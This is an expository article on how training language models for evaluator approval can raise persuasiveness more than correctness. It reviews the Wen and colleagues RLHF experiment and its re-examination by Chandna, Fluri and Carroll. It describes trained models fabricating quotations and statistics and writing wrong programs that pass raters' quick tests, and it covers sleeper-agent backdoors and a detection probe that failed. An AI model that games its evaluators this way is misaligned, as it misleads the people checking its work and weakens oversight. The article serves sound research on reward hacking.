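# Evidence that training AI for evaluators' approval raises persuasiveness more than correctness

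## How approval can rise without correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good output but can ask someone which of two outputs is better. It is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers it alongside a newer stage in which a program checks the answer. Often no program can check advice, long arguments or plans, so a person or another AI model has to score them.

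The evaluator's judgment can be mistaken, so a model in training (called the policy) can win more approval either by being right more often or by making its errors harder to spot. The training score is the same either way. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a gain in approval comes from each source.

### From judgments to a training score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good responses written by people, so that it follows instructions. Then they collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In one example from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the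 annotator prefers it. The comparison records the annotator's choice but not the reasons for it, which may include the correct name, the fuller sentence and the cautious tone.

From many such choices developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The fit assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

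P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards have even odds of being preferred, and if response A's reward is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance. In the optimization step that follows, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy that drifts far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

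Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without training the policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which draws N responses from the policy, scores each one and returns the top scorer. The outputs that reach the user are therefore no longer typical of the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that selection multiplies a response's probability in proportion to U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the policy's outputs that the response outscores. With N = 100, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely to be returned, and a response at the median is almost never returned. Any trait that is more common among the top scorers, whether wanted or not, becomes more common in the output.

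### Correctness, approval and the training score

For a policy that writes programs, correctness is whether a program passes a full set of tests that the evaluator does not control. Approval is whether a programmer with ten minutes to review it judges it correct. The training score is the number that the optimizer raises, which might be a reward model's output or the result of two easy tests that imitate what a hurried programmer would try. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built their experiment with human raters on this distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

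Reward hacking means raising the training score by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task. When the score rises but human approval doesn't, people can usually see the problem, such as when a reward model gives a high score to a rambling answer that readers dislike. It is worse when approval rises but correctness doesn't, because the person checking the output finds nothing wrong with it.

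The best-known measurements concern the visible gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave a reward model of 6 billion parameters the role of the human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized policies against the smaller models, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N with N as high as 60,000. The smaller models' scores kept climbing. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N the curve had a simple form,

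true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures the distance from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the data behind it. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern across later training methods and model sizes.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote its usual wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But Gao and colleagues did not use an answer key. They treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so their experiment could not detect flaws in that model's judgments. Their curves also do not cover the problem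 that raters may pick options that only appear to match what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the evaluator accepts or rejects each output, and let c be the share of outputs that are correct. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. Then

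approval = c × (true positive rate) + (1 − c) × (false positive rate).

The identity requires no assumptions about psychology or training. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive it from the law of total probability in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, where approval is 100% whatever the policy's accuracy.

Now take a policy that is right half the time, and an evaluator who accepts 70% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Approval is half of 70% plus half of 40%, or 55%. If training lifts the false positive rate to 65% and changes nothing else, approval climbs to 67.5% and correctness stays at 50%. Other changes would have produced the same approval rate:

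| What changes | Correct outputs | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 50% | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Correct outputs become easier to recognise | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| More outputs are correct | 92% | 70% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing and more common | 25% | 70% | 67% | 67.5% |

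Approval can rise without correctness even when the evaluator isn't being misled. If a model learns to explain its correct answers more clearly, the evaluator approves more of them (a higher true positive rate) and makes fewer mistakes. Rising approval with flat correctness is therefore evidence of misleading answers only if the false positive rate, the share of incorrect answers that the evaluator approves, also rises.

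In the table's example, the policy would have to go from 50% right to 92% right to gain 12.5 points of approval through correctness alone. It could gain the same amount by raising the false positive rate by 25 points. Each extra point of correctness adds only 0.3 points of approval, the difference between the two acceptance rates, because the evaluator already accepts many wrong outputs and rejects many correct ones. That difference shrinks as wrong outputs become more convincing. If the evaluator accepted 70% of correct outputs and 65% of wrong ones, going from 50% right to 100% right would add only 2.5 points. The incentive to be correct therefore weakens as the policy becomes better at persuading, at least while the evaluator stays the same.

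### A simple selection model

The identity describes where a gain in approval went and leaves open why an optimizer would send it there. A toy model of best-of-N selection helps with that. It is an illustration and not a description of any real evaluator. Let each candidate output have a true quality, and let the evaluator's score be

score = true quality + evaluator error,

with quality and error independent and both normally distributed. The error includes everything that moves the evaluator without making the output better, such as confident phrasing.

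When the top scorer is kept from 100 candidates with independent, normally distributed scores, its score lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect evaluator, quality would also rise by 2.51 standard deviations. With an imperfect one, according to Gao and colleagues, the rise in the score in this model divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

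If quality and error are equally spread out, each rises by about 1.77 standard deviations. If error has three times the spread of quality, its variance is nine times as large and it accounts for nine tenths of the gain. Measured in standard deviations of quality, error then rises by about 7.1 and quality by about 0.79. The winning output is a little better than average, but its appeal far exceeds its quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Choosing from more candidates does not improve the ratio, since the best of 10,000 gains about 1.2 in quality and 11 in error.

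If the candidates do not differ in quality, the whole gain in approval comes from the evaluator's error. When a question is too hard for the policy, for example, all 100 candidates may be wrong, even though some are better argued than others. How much an optimizer can improve correctness therefore depends on the policy and the task as well as on the evaluator.

The model is crude, but recent measurements fit its general shape. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of truth and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. The largest true gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which means that five hundred times as many comparisons increased it by only about 40%.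 They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. The result supports this general account of selection, but because a model again stood in for the truth, it doesn't show that human errors are normally distributed or independent of quality.

### Slower, flat or falling

When training raises approval, correctness may rise more slowly, stay flat, or fall. Writers on reward hacking often don't distinguish between these outcomes, though they call for different responses. If correctness is rising slowly, the evaluator is inefficient, but if it is falling, the developer would do better to stop training.

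With independent normal errors, quality always rises as long as the candidates differ in quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. Among the very top scorers, score and quality are barely correlated, but average quality keeps increasing. They use "weak" for cases where quality stops short of its maximum however hard one optimizes, and "strong" for cases where it falls towards its minimum.

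Quality may fall if it is linked to error, a possibility the simple model leaves out. A fabricated quotation, for example, makes an answer both worse and more convincing. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when linked quality and error are normally distributed, quality still rises as long as it varies more than the error does. Otherwise, it can fall. If the error has three times the spread of quality and the two have a correlation of −0.5, picking the best of 100 answers lowers quality by about half a standard deviation and raises error by 7.1 of the same units. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find harm even without such a link when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous.

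Quality can also fall because optimization reaches unusual outputs, where the evaluator's usual ways of judging no longer work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, and calls the milder loss caused by noise regressional Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths a reward model has seen, but worse far beyond it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise could not have produced a decline.

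A small numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimising for a reward model's scores can first raise acceptability and then lower it. A policy produces output A 49% of the time, output B 49% of the time and output C 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because C has a feature that the reward model wrongly counts in its favour. The original example applies reinforcement learning to these figures, but the calculation here uses best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs and is easier to follow by hand. With no selection, average acceptability is 74%. With the best of four, it rises to 84%, mostly because B is selected less often. With the best of 100, C is selected in 87% of cases and acceptability falls to 47%.

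In between, at N = 19, the average is back at 74%. An experimenter who compared only the starting policy with the best of 19 would conclude that selection had not changed quality, missing both the improvement and the decline under way. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. A before-and-after comparison cannot show where quality reversed, so a flat result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks unless the experimenters also measured some points in between.

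### What an experiment has to measure

To distinguish the outcomes, an experiment needs a measure of correctness that is independent of the evaluator, such as a full set of tests for a program or the verdict of experts who had unlimited time. It must also measure approval from the evaluators the claim is about. If the claim is about people, a rising reward-model score is not enough, because the policy may have found outputs that get high scores from the reward model but that people don't approve of.

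It then needs the false positive rate before and after training, which depends on which wrong outputs are counted. Suppose half of a policy's wrong outputs contain obvious mistakes, which the evaluator accepts 15% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which the evaluator accepts 65% of the time. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects only the outputs with obvious mistakes, the rate rises to 65%, even though the policy has become more correct and the remaining wrong outputs are no more persuasive than before. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting false positives only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. As a result, putting their false positive rates into the identity will not exactly reproduce their approval figures.

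Old error rates cannot stand in for new ones either. The identity can be turned round to estimate correctness from approval:

c = (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the worked example, an experimenter who reused the evaluator's error rates from before training would estimate correctness after training at 92%, when it is still 50%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is judging. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 percentage points for one model's answers and by only 9 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates can even reverse their ranking, with a confidence interval that excludes the right answer. Fiedler compared two separate models, not one model before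 and after training, but training a model against an evaluator gives more reason to expect the rates to shift.

The last requirement is a comparison policy trained in the same way from the same starting point, but scored on correctness. If its correctness does not improve either, the task may be too hard for it or the training may be faulty, and flat correctness under approval training is weak evidence about the evaluator. If its correctness does improve, better answers were within reach and training on approval failed to find them. The comparison policy's false positive rate matters too, because some of the rise in that rate under approval training might come with further training on any score.

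## The 2024 experiment with human raters

In an experiment released in September 2024, Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. They paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. After training, people approved more of the outputs, although the outputs were correct no more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

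In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the training setup. They found that the training code had cut most of the stories too short for anyone to answer the questions, and the result did not reappear in the one setting they repaired.

The raters judged only the start and the end of training, so the human evaluation would have missed any rise and fall in between.

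### Two tasks and three training scores

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a public dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question originally has four options, and three to five people with no time limit determined which is right. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes, so random guessing would be right half the time. The policy had to choose one of the two and write an argument for it.

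The programming problems come from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises. They have an average of 34 tests each, which people wrote without time pressure. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For reading, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained each policy against an automatic score with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used three such scores, two for reading and one for programming.

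The task-specific reading score was a reward model that imitated human verdicts on answers presented with arguments. Its 8,525 training examples came from an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no time limit. The general reading score was a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one. Developers widely used Arena rankings to evaluate and advertise their models, so the setting with the general score is the closest to ordinary practice.

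For programming, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated how raters checked programs. In a pilot study, raters had mostly written a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, with no large numbers or complicated text. Under the rule, a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, even if it failed all the others, and 0 if it didn't. The easiest tests were those that most of the starting policy's programs could pass.

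The rule, based on two easy tests, approximated a hurried programmer's judgment well. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). The full set of tests, which measured whether the code was correct, had a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts, at 0.49.

No policy received the raters' verdicts during training. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes misleading the raters harder than fooling the training score, which gives the policy direct feedback. Any tricks the policy learned from the score had to work on the raters without further training.

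### The raters

Wen and colleagues hired 45 reading raters through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, and kept 10. Everyone first judged ten practice items. The researchers dropped reading raters who were wrong too often, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and programmers who submitted answers that appeared to come from ChatGPT or wrote careless tests. The remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than the original group.

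Raters on the reading task had three minutes to decide which of the two options was right, with the passage, the question and the policy's argument on screen. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so raters could look things up in it but not read it all. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into a chatbot.

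Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence.

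That scheme encouraged programmers to claim certainty. Someone who thought a program had an even chance of being right could expect $5 from declaring full confidence that it was right or wrong, $3 from declaring 75%, and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities. The yes-or-no verdicts are less affected, since being correct always paid more than being wrong at the same level of confidence.

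The software assigned questions at random and never showed a rater the same question twice, because a second look might have made the judgment easier. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

### Approval, correctness and error

For each task the raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions. These are the results that Wen and colleagues report:

| Training score | Approval | Correctness | Rater error | False positive rate |
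|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | up 6.0 points | little change | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | down 1.8 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | little change | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Rater error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether the rater accepted an incorrect answer or rejected a correct one. On the reading task, raters were not much better than chance before the model was trained. After it was trained on the task-specific score, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

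According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's ICLR post, the reading policy was right about 52% of the time before training on the Chatbot Arena score and about 50% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. The programming policy started at about 35%.

The published changes are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Every approved output is either right or wrong, and every rater error is either an approval of a wrong output or a rejection of a right one. With each quantity measured as a share of all outputs, it follows that

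change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in rater error − change in correctness) / 2.

For the Chatbot Arena setting, this comes to (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so wrong outputs account for all but a tenth of a point of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If correctness stayed level in the programming setting, wrong outputs account for the whole rise there too. With the task-specific reading score, again assuming level correctness, raters approved about 10.8 points more wrong outputs and 4.8 points fewer right ones. Approval rose by only 6 points in that setting, but error increased more than in the other two.

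The false positive rates cover only the questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so fixing easy mistakes could not have raised them. Each question in the reading task has only two options, so when both versions are wrong they have picked the same answer, and only their arguments differ. The increase from 46.7% to 70.2% on that task is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much more persuasive the arguments became. The programming task gives a less direct measure, because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

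The restriction also makes the sample smaller. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those where both versions were right or both were wrong, in balanced numbers, which leaves about 100 questions for each false positive rate. They drew the other 50 from questions where only one version was right, then reweighted the results to estimate approval, correctness and rater error for the task as a whole. If each output received one verdict, the difference between two false positive rates has a standard error of around 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, though their exact size is uncertain. The results also varied between the two reading settings. The starting policy was the same in both, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, with a different set of shared mistakes.

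The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones, with increases for 71% in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the Chatbot Arena setting and 90% in programming. A paired t-test, which compares each rater's error rate on the two policies, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result is the weakest statistically because it had only ten raters.

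The raters also didn't try less hard when judging the trained policy's outputs. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes on both policies' outputs. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, more of them judged wrong answers to be right with 100% confidence. On the programming task, their confidence shifted mainly towards 75%, even though they stood to earn more by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

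For each task, the experiment used one kind of rater, one time limit, and yes-or-no verdicts. Wen and colleagues list the raters' ability and the form of their feedback as factors still to be varied. A rater on the reading task who had an hour instead of three minutes could check every quotation against the passage, and the experiment cannot show how much of the effect would then remain.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

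On the reading task, the policy made up evidence both before and after training, but the made-up evidence became more convincing. Before training, it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and raters noticed.

One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions gave the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The starting policy's output contained a loose argument that publishers would save on costs and attract more authors. The trained policy's output contained what looked like long quotations from the article, with named economists, dates and a claimed gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics "in the article" as a reason. Wen and colleagues classify those statistics as fabricated. Even if accurate, they would describe gains to national economies,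 which have little to do with publishers' income.

The trained policy also got better at choosing real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. Another question asked what the Belphins in a science-fiction story are. Both versions of the policy wrongly answered that they are an alien race, and both quoted from the story. The rater judged that the starting policy's quotation did not support its answer, but that the trained policy had provided the evidence needed. Checking quotations against the passage can catch invented ones, but it does not help much here because the quotations are real.

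Arguments also became more consistent after training. In one case the starting policy began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and the rater saw that it could not be trusted. The trained policy usually kept to one answer. When its reasoning was faulty, the error was more often a single invalid step in an argument that otherwise read well.

A reader would want an argument for a right answer to be consistent and to include relevant quotations. These qualities help the reader choose only if the policy argues better for right answers than for wrong ones. This policy chose the right answer about as often as it would have by guessing, and it had learned to argue well for whatever it chose, so the quality of an argument was weak evidence of whether the answer was correct.

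The programs that misled raters mostly did so by passing the raters' own tests. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the policy had never seen them. In one problem, the task was to determine whether a set of points can be divided between two parallel lines. The trained policy's program printed "Yes" whenever there were exactly three points. That answer is right unless the three points lie on a single line, so a rater who tried a small example would probably have seen a correct answer. The program passed all three of the rater's tests but only 32.6% of the full set.

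The code was also harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained policy had fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program. In one example, the programs had to decide whether a stretch of a list could be rearranged to add up to zero. The starting policy put its rule in a function called "check", where the rater could see that it was wrong. The trained policy wrote nested loops and conditions with no functions. The rater resorted to writing tests, which the program passed. On the full set of tests, the trained policy's program passed 26.8%, while the program the rater had rejected passed 58.3%.

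Raters often first looked for code that would crash on unusual input, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. It is odd to count this as misleading, since fewer crashes are an improvement in themselves.

The same doubt applies more widely to the programming result. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, so one that fails a single test out of 34 counts the same as one that fails them all. A policy trained to pass the two easiest tests should write wrong programs that work on more simple inputs, so part of the rise in false positives may come from programs that are closer to being right. The published examples are mixed. In two pairs, the trained policy's program passed far fewer of the full tests than the starting policy's, and in two others it passed more (26.8% against none, and 44.7% against 34.2%). The reading result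 does not have this problem, because the two versions gave the same wrong answer.

### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained a reading policy that was rewarded only for choosing the right answer and a programming policy that was rewarded only for passing every test. Raters then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness went up, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect scores. Wen and colleagues conclude that their training procedure worked and that the flaws in the original scores led the policies to exploit the raters' weaknesses.

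This is a good comparison for programming, because the only change was to score answers on all the tests instead of two easy ones. Raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth more closely. For reading, changing the score removed the reward model's errors but also removed any reward for a convincing argument. The policy learned to pick better answers without learning to explain them, and raters often marked its arguments "unsure", which counted as rejection. Its lower false positive rate might therefore be due as much to weak arguments as to an accurate score. A run that rewarded both correct answers and good arguments would have separated the two explanations.

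Approval also tracked correctness poorly for the raters in this run. A developer choosing between the finished policies by human approval would have preferred those trained on the flawed scores, which were less correct.

### Unintended and induced misleading

Wen and colleagues call what they observed "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. By their definition, a case qualifies if people are misled and nobody chose the reward, the training data or the prompts to mislead them. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone or had any internal record that its answer was wrong.

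Most earlier examples met only one of the two conditions. In one well-known case, an AI steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points. In another, a summarizer trained on a word-overlap score wrote barely readable text. Nobody intended either result, but both failures were easy to see. Other studies produced models that misled people, or might do so, but the researchers caused this deliberately by telling the model to deceive, fine-tuning it on harmful behaviour or giving it a reward built to be gamed. Wen and colleagues call this "I-Sophistry", for "intended". Such studies leave room to doubt that the behaviour would arise without the researchers' help, and the experiment was meant to address that doubt.

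They also tested whether a method that detects misleading outputs when researchers induce them would detect unintended ones. The method, developed by MacDiarmid and colleagues, uses a probe, which is meant to estimate a property of an output from the model's internal activity as it processes the text. Researchers build the probe by giving the model a question, such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracting one pattern of activity from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activity, and the probe scores each new output by how far its activity points in that direction.

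The probe had scored 99.3% AUROC on a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the probe by adding a small trained network and searched over settings, but the best result they found on their own programming policy was still not much better than guessing.

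The researchers conclude that a method's success at detecting deliberately built examples is a poor guide to whether it will detect misleading outputs that arise in training. There is a simple explanation for the difference. A sleeper agent writes good or bad code depending on the trigger, so its internal activity has to differ between the two. A policy that has learned a style of programming that gets past quick checks may be in much the same state whether its program works or not. If so, there was no difference for the probe to detect, and a better probe of the same kind would also fail.

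Developers usually catch reward hacking by reading a few examples. Wen and colleagues argue that this is unreliable here because outputs that mislead human raters can also mislead developers.

The label "unintended" applies only if the training setup was ordinary, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that it was. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues stand by the label but call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. If the setup was too artificial, the experiment belongs with the induced examples. It would still show that a policy trained on an automatic score can learn to mislead people who took no part in its training, but it would be much weaker evidence of how often standard training has that effect.

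## A re-examination of the 2024 experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the 2024 experiment by studying the same effect with AI feedback in place of human feedback, while Fluri was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. They reran the published code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena score. The training score rose and correctness fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported, but the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that came with the code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its makers had not known. The three researchers then searched the code for the cause.

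The re-examination appeared on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and ICLR carried a version among its 2026 blog posts. It found that the model trained on the reading task usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and that the reward model could not check its answers. In a rerun that gave both models the full story and also used a newer model and new prompts, correctness rose together with the training score. The re-examination did not repeat the human study.

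### What the policy and the reward models received

The code kept only about the first 482 tokens (roughly 350 words) of each story, while the average story has about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at once, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

To see how much the cut mattered, the auditors gave OpenAI's GPT-4o both versions of each story, with the question and the two options, and asked whether the shortened version still settled the answer. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, which were held back for testing. It picked the right answer for 95% of the training examples and 92% of the validation examples, so it was accurate enough to be a reasonable judge. But the test was whether the shortened version led to the answer "unambiguously", and some stories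 that failed this strict standard may still have favoured one option.

These figures put a low ceiling on correctness. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would be right on about 57% of the validation questions (13.6% plus half of 86.4%). The published policy started at about 52%, so training could have added only around five points, plus whatever the policy could infer from the wording of the questions and options. Flat correctness on the reading task is therefore weak evidence of what the policy would have learned from complete stories.

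Correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded only right answers, but that check could not have detected that most of the questions were unanswerable. If the run used the same shortened stories, the improvement could have come from the few answerable questions and from hints in the wording.

The missing text probably also explains many of the invented quotations. A policy that must support its answer with evidence from a story, but has received only a tenth of that story, often has to make the evidence up. And if it gives the same letter for nearly every question, it is arguing for answers that don't depend on the story.

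Neither reward model received any of the story. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts without it, and both scored the policy's arguments given only the question and the answer options. The auditors conclude that neither could reward correctness. That may be slightly too strong, since correct answers might on average be easier to defend well, but a reward model without the text cannot distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

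The ICLR post also complains that the 2024 paper mentions none of this. The paper's appendix table of training data does list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received the start of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

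The flaws in the programming task are milder. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed text in roughly 30 to 35% of cases, and limited the policy's programs to the same length. A program cut off at the limit will usually fail its tests, so training would favour compact code. The auditors suggest that this may be why the trained policy's programs were harder to read. They did not test this, and in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

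There are two other reasons to think that the programming result depends less on the flaws. First, the training score came from running each program on two real tests, so unlike the reading scores, it was always tied to the facts. Second, when Wen and colleagues trained a programming policy on the full set of tests, its correctness rose. Assuming that run had the same length limits, the policy could have learned to write better programs, but training on two easy tests did not teach it to.

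### The rerun with full stories

The auditors repaired one of the three original settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and changed several things at once. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a slightly larger model with a 128,000-token context window, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the new policy write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The original policy had chosen first and argued afterwards, so its argument could not affect its choice.

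They also rewrote the prompts to resemble those in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment. The new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. They include a warning to the policy that it will lose points for unverified quotations, and an instruction to the reward model to give low scores to wrong answers.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. The new policy's answers also became fairly evenly split between A and B.

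Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish a response. The auditors' accuracy curve for the training run starts at 36% and ends at 70%. Because 36% is well below chance, many early responses probably contained no usable answer. The auditors report that early in training the policy sometimes used up its length limit on reasoning before it chose an answer. They attribute the low starting accuracy mainly to their own limited fine-tuning, so part of the rise may be the recovery of an ability that Llama 3.1 already had. But finishing more responses cannot lift a guessing policy above 50%, so a final accuracy of 70% or more required some information about which answers were correct.

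To find out whether that information came from the stories, the auditors ran the new setup again with the old restrictions. The policy received shortened stories and the reward model received none. This kind of test, in which researchers undo one change and keep the others, is called an ablation. These are the results, with the combination that nobody has run:

| Model and prompts | Stories | Accuracy | Reward hacking, as the auditors define it |
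|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Complete for both | 49% to 72% | No |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Near chance | No |
| Llama 2, answer first | Complete for both | Not run | Not run |

The ablation shows that the accuracy came from using complete stories. With the same model and prompts, the policy hardly learned to answer correctly when the stories were incomplete.

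This result fits less well with the auditors' statement in the ICLR post that the reward hacking in the original training was "entirely due" to the stories being cut and the reward model not seeing them. If that were so, bringing back those two flaws should have brought back the hacking, but with the newer model and prompts it did not. The flaws may still have been necessary in the original setup. Showing that would take a run with Llama 2, the old prompts and complete stories, but the average story is too long for Llama 2. The auditors doubt that Llama 2 would have exploited the score to the same extent if it could have gained so much by being right, which is plausible but untested.

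They acknowledge that either the new model or the new prompts could have made the hacking disappear, and they did not test the two separately. They argue that the original result is fragile in both cases, because it fails to carry over either to another model or to slightly more realistic prompts. The quotation checker may be part of the explanation. If it stayed in place during the ablation, it would still have flagged every invented quotation to a reward model that had no story. Those flags would have given the reward model some information about the story and penalized the trick that the 2024 policy relied on.

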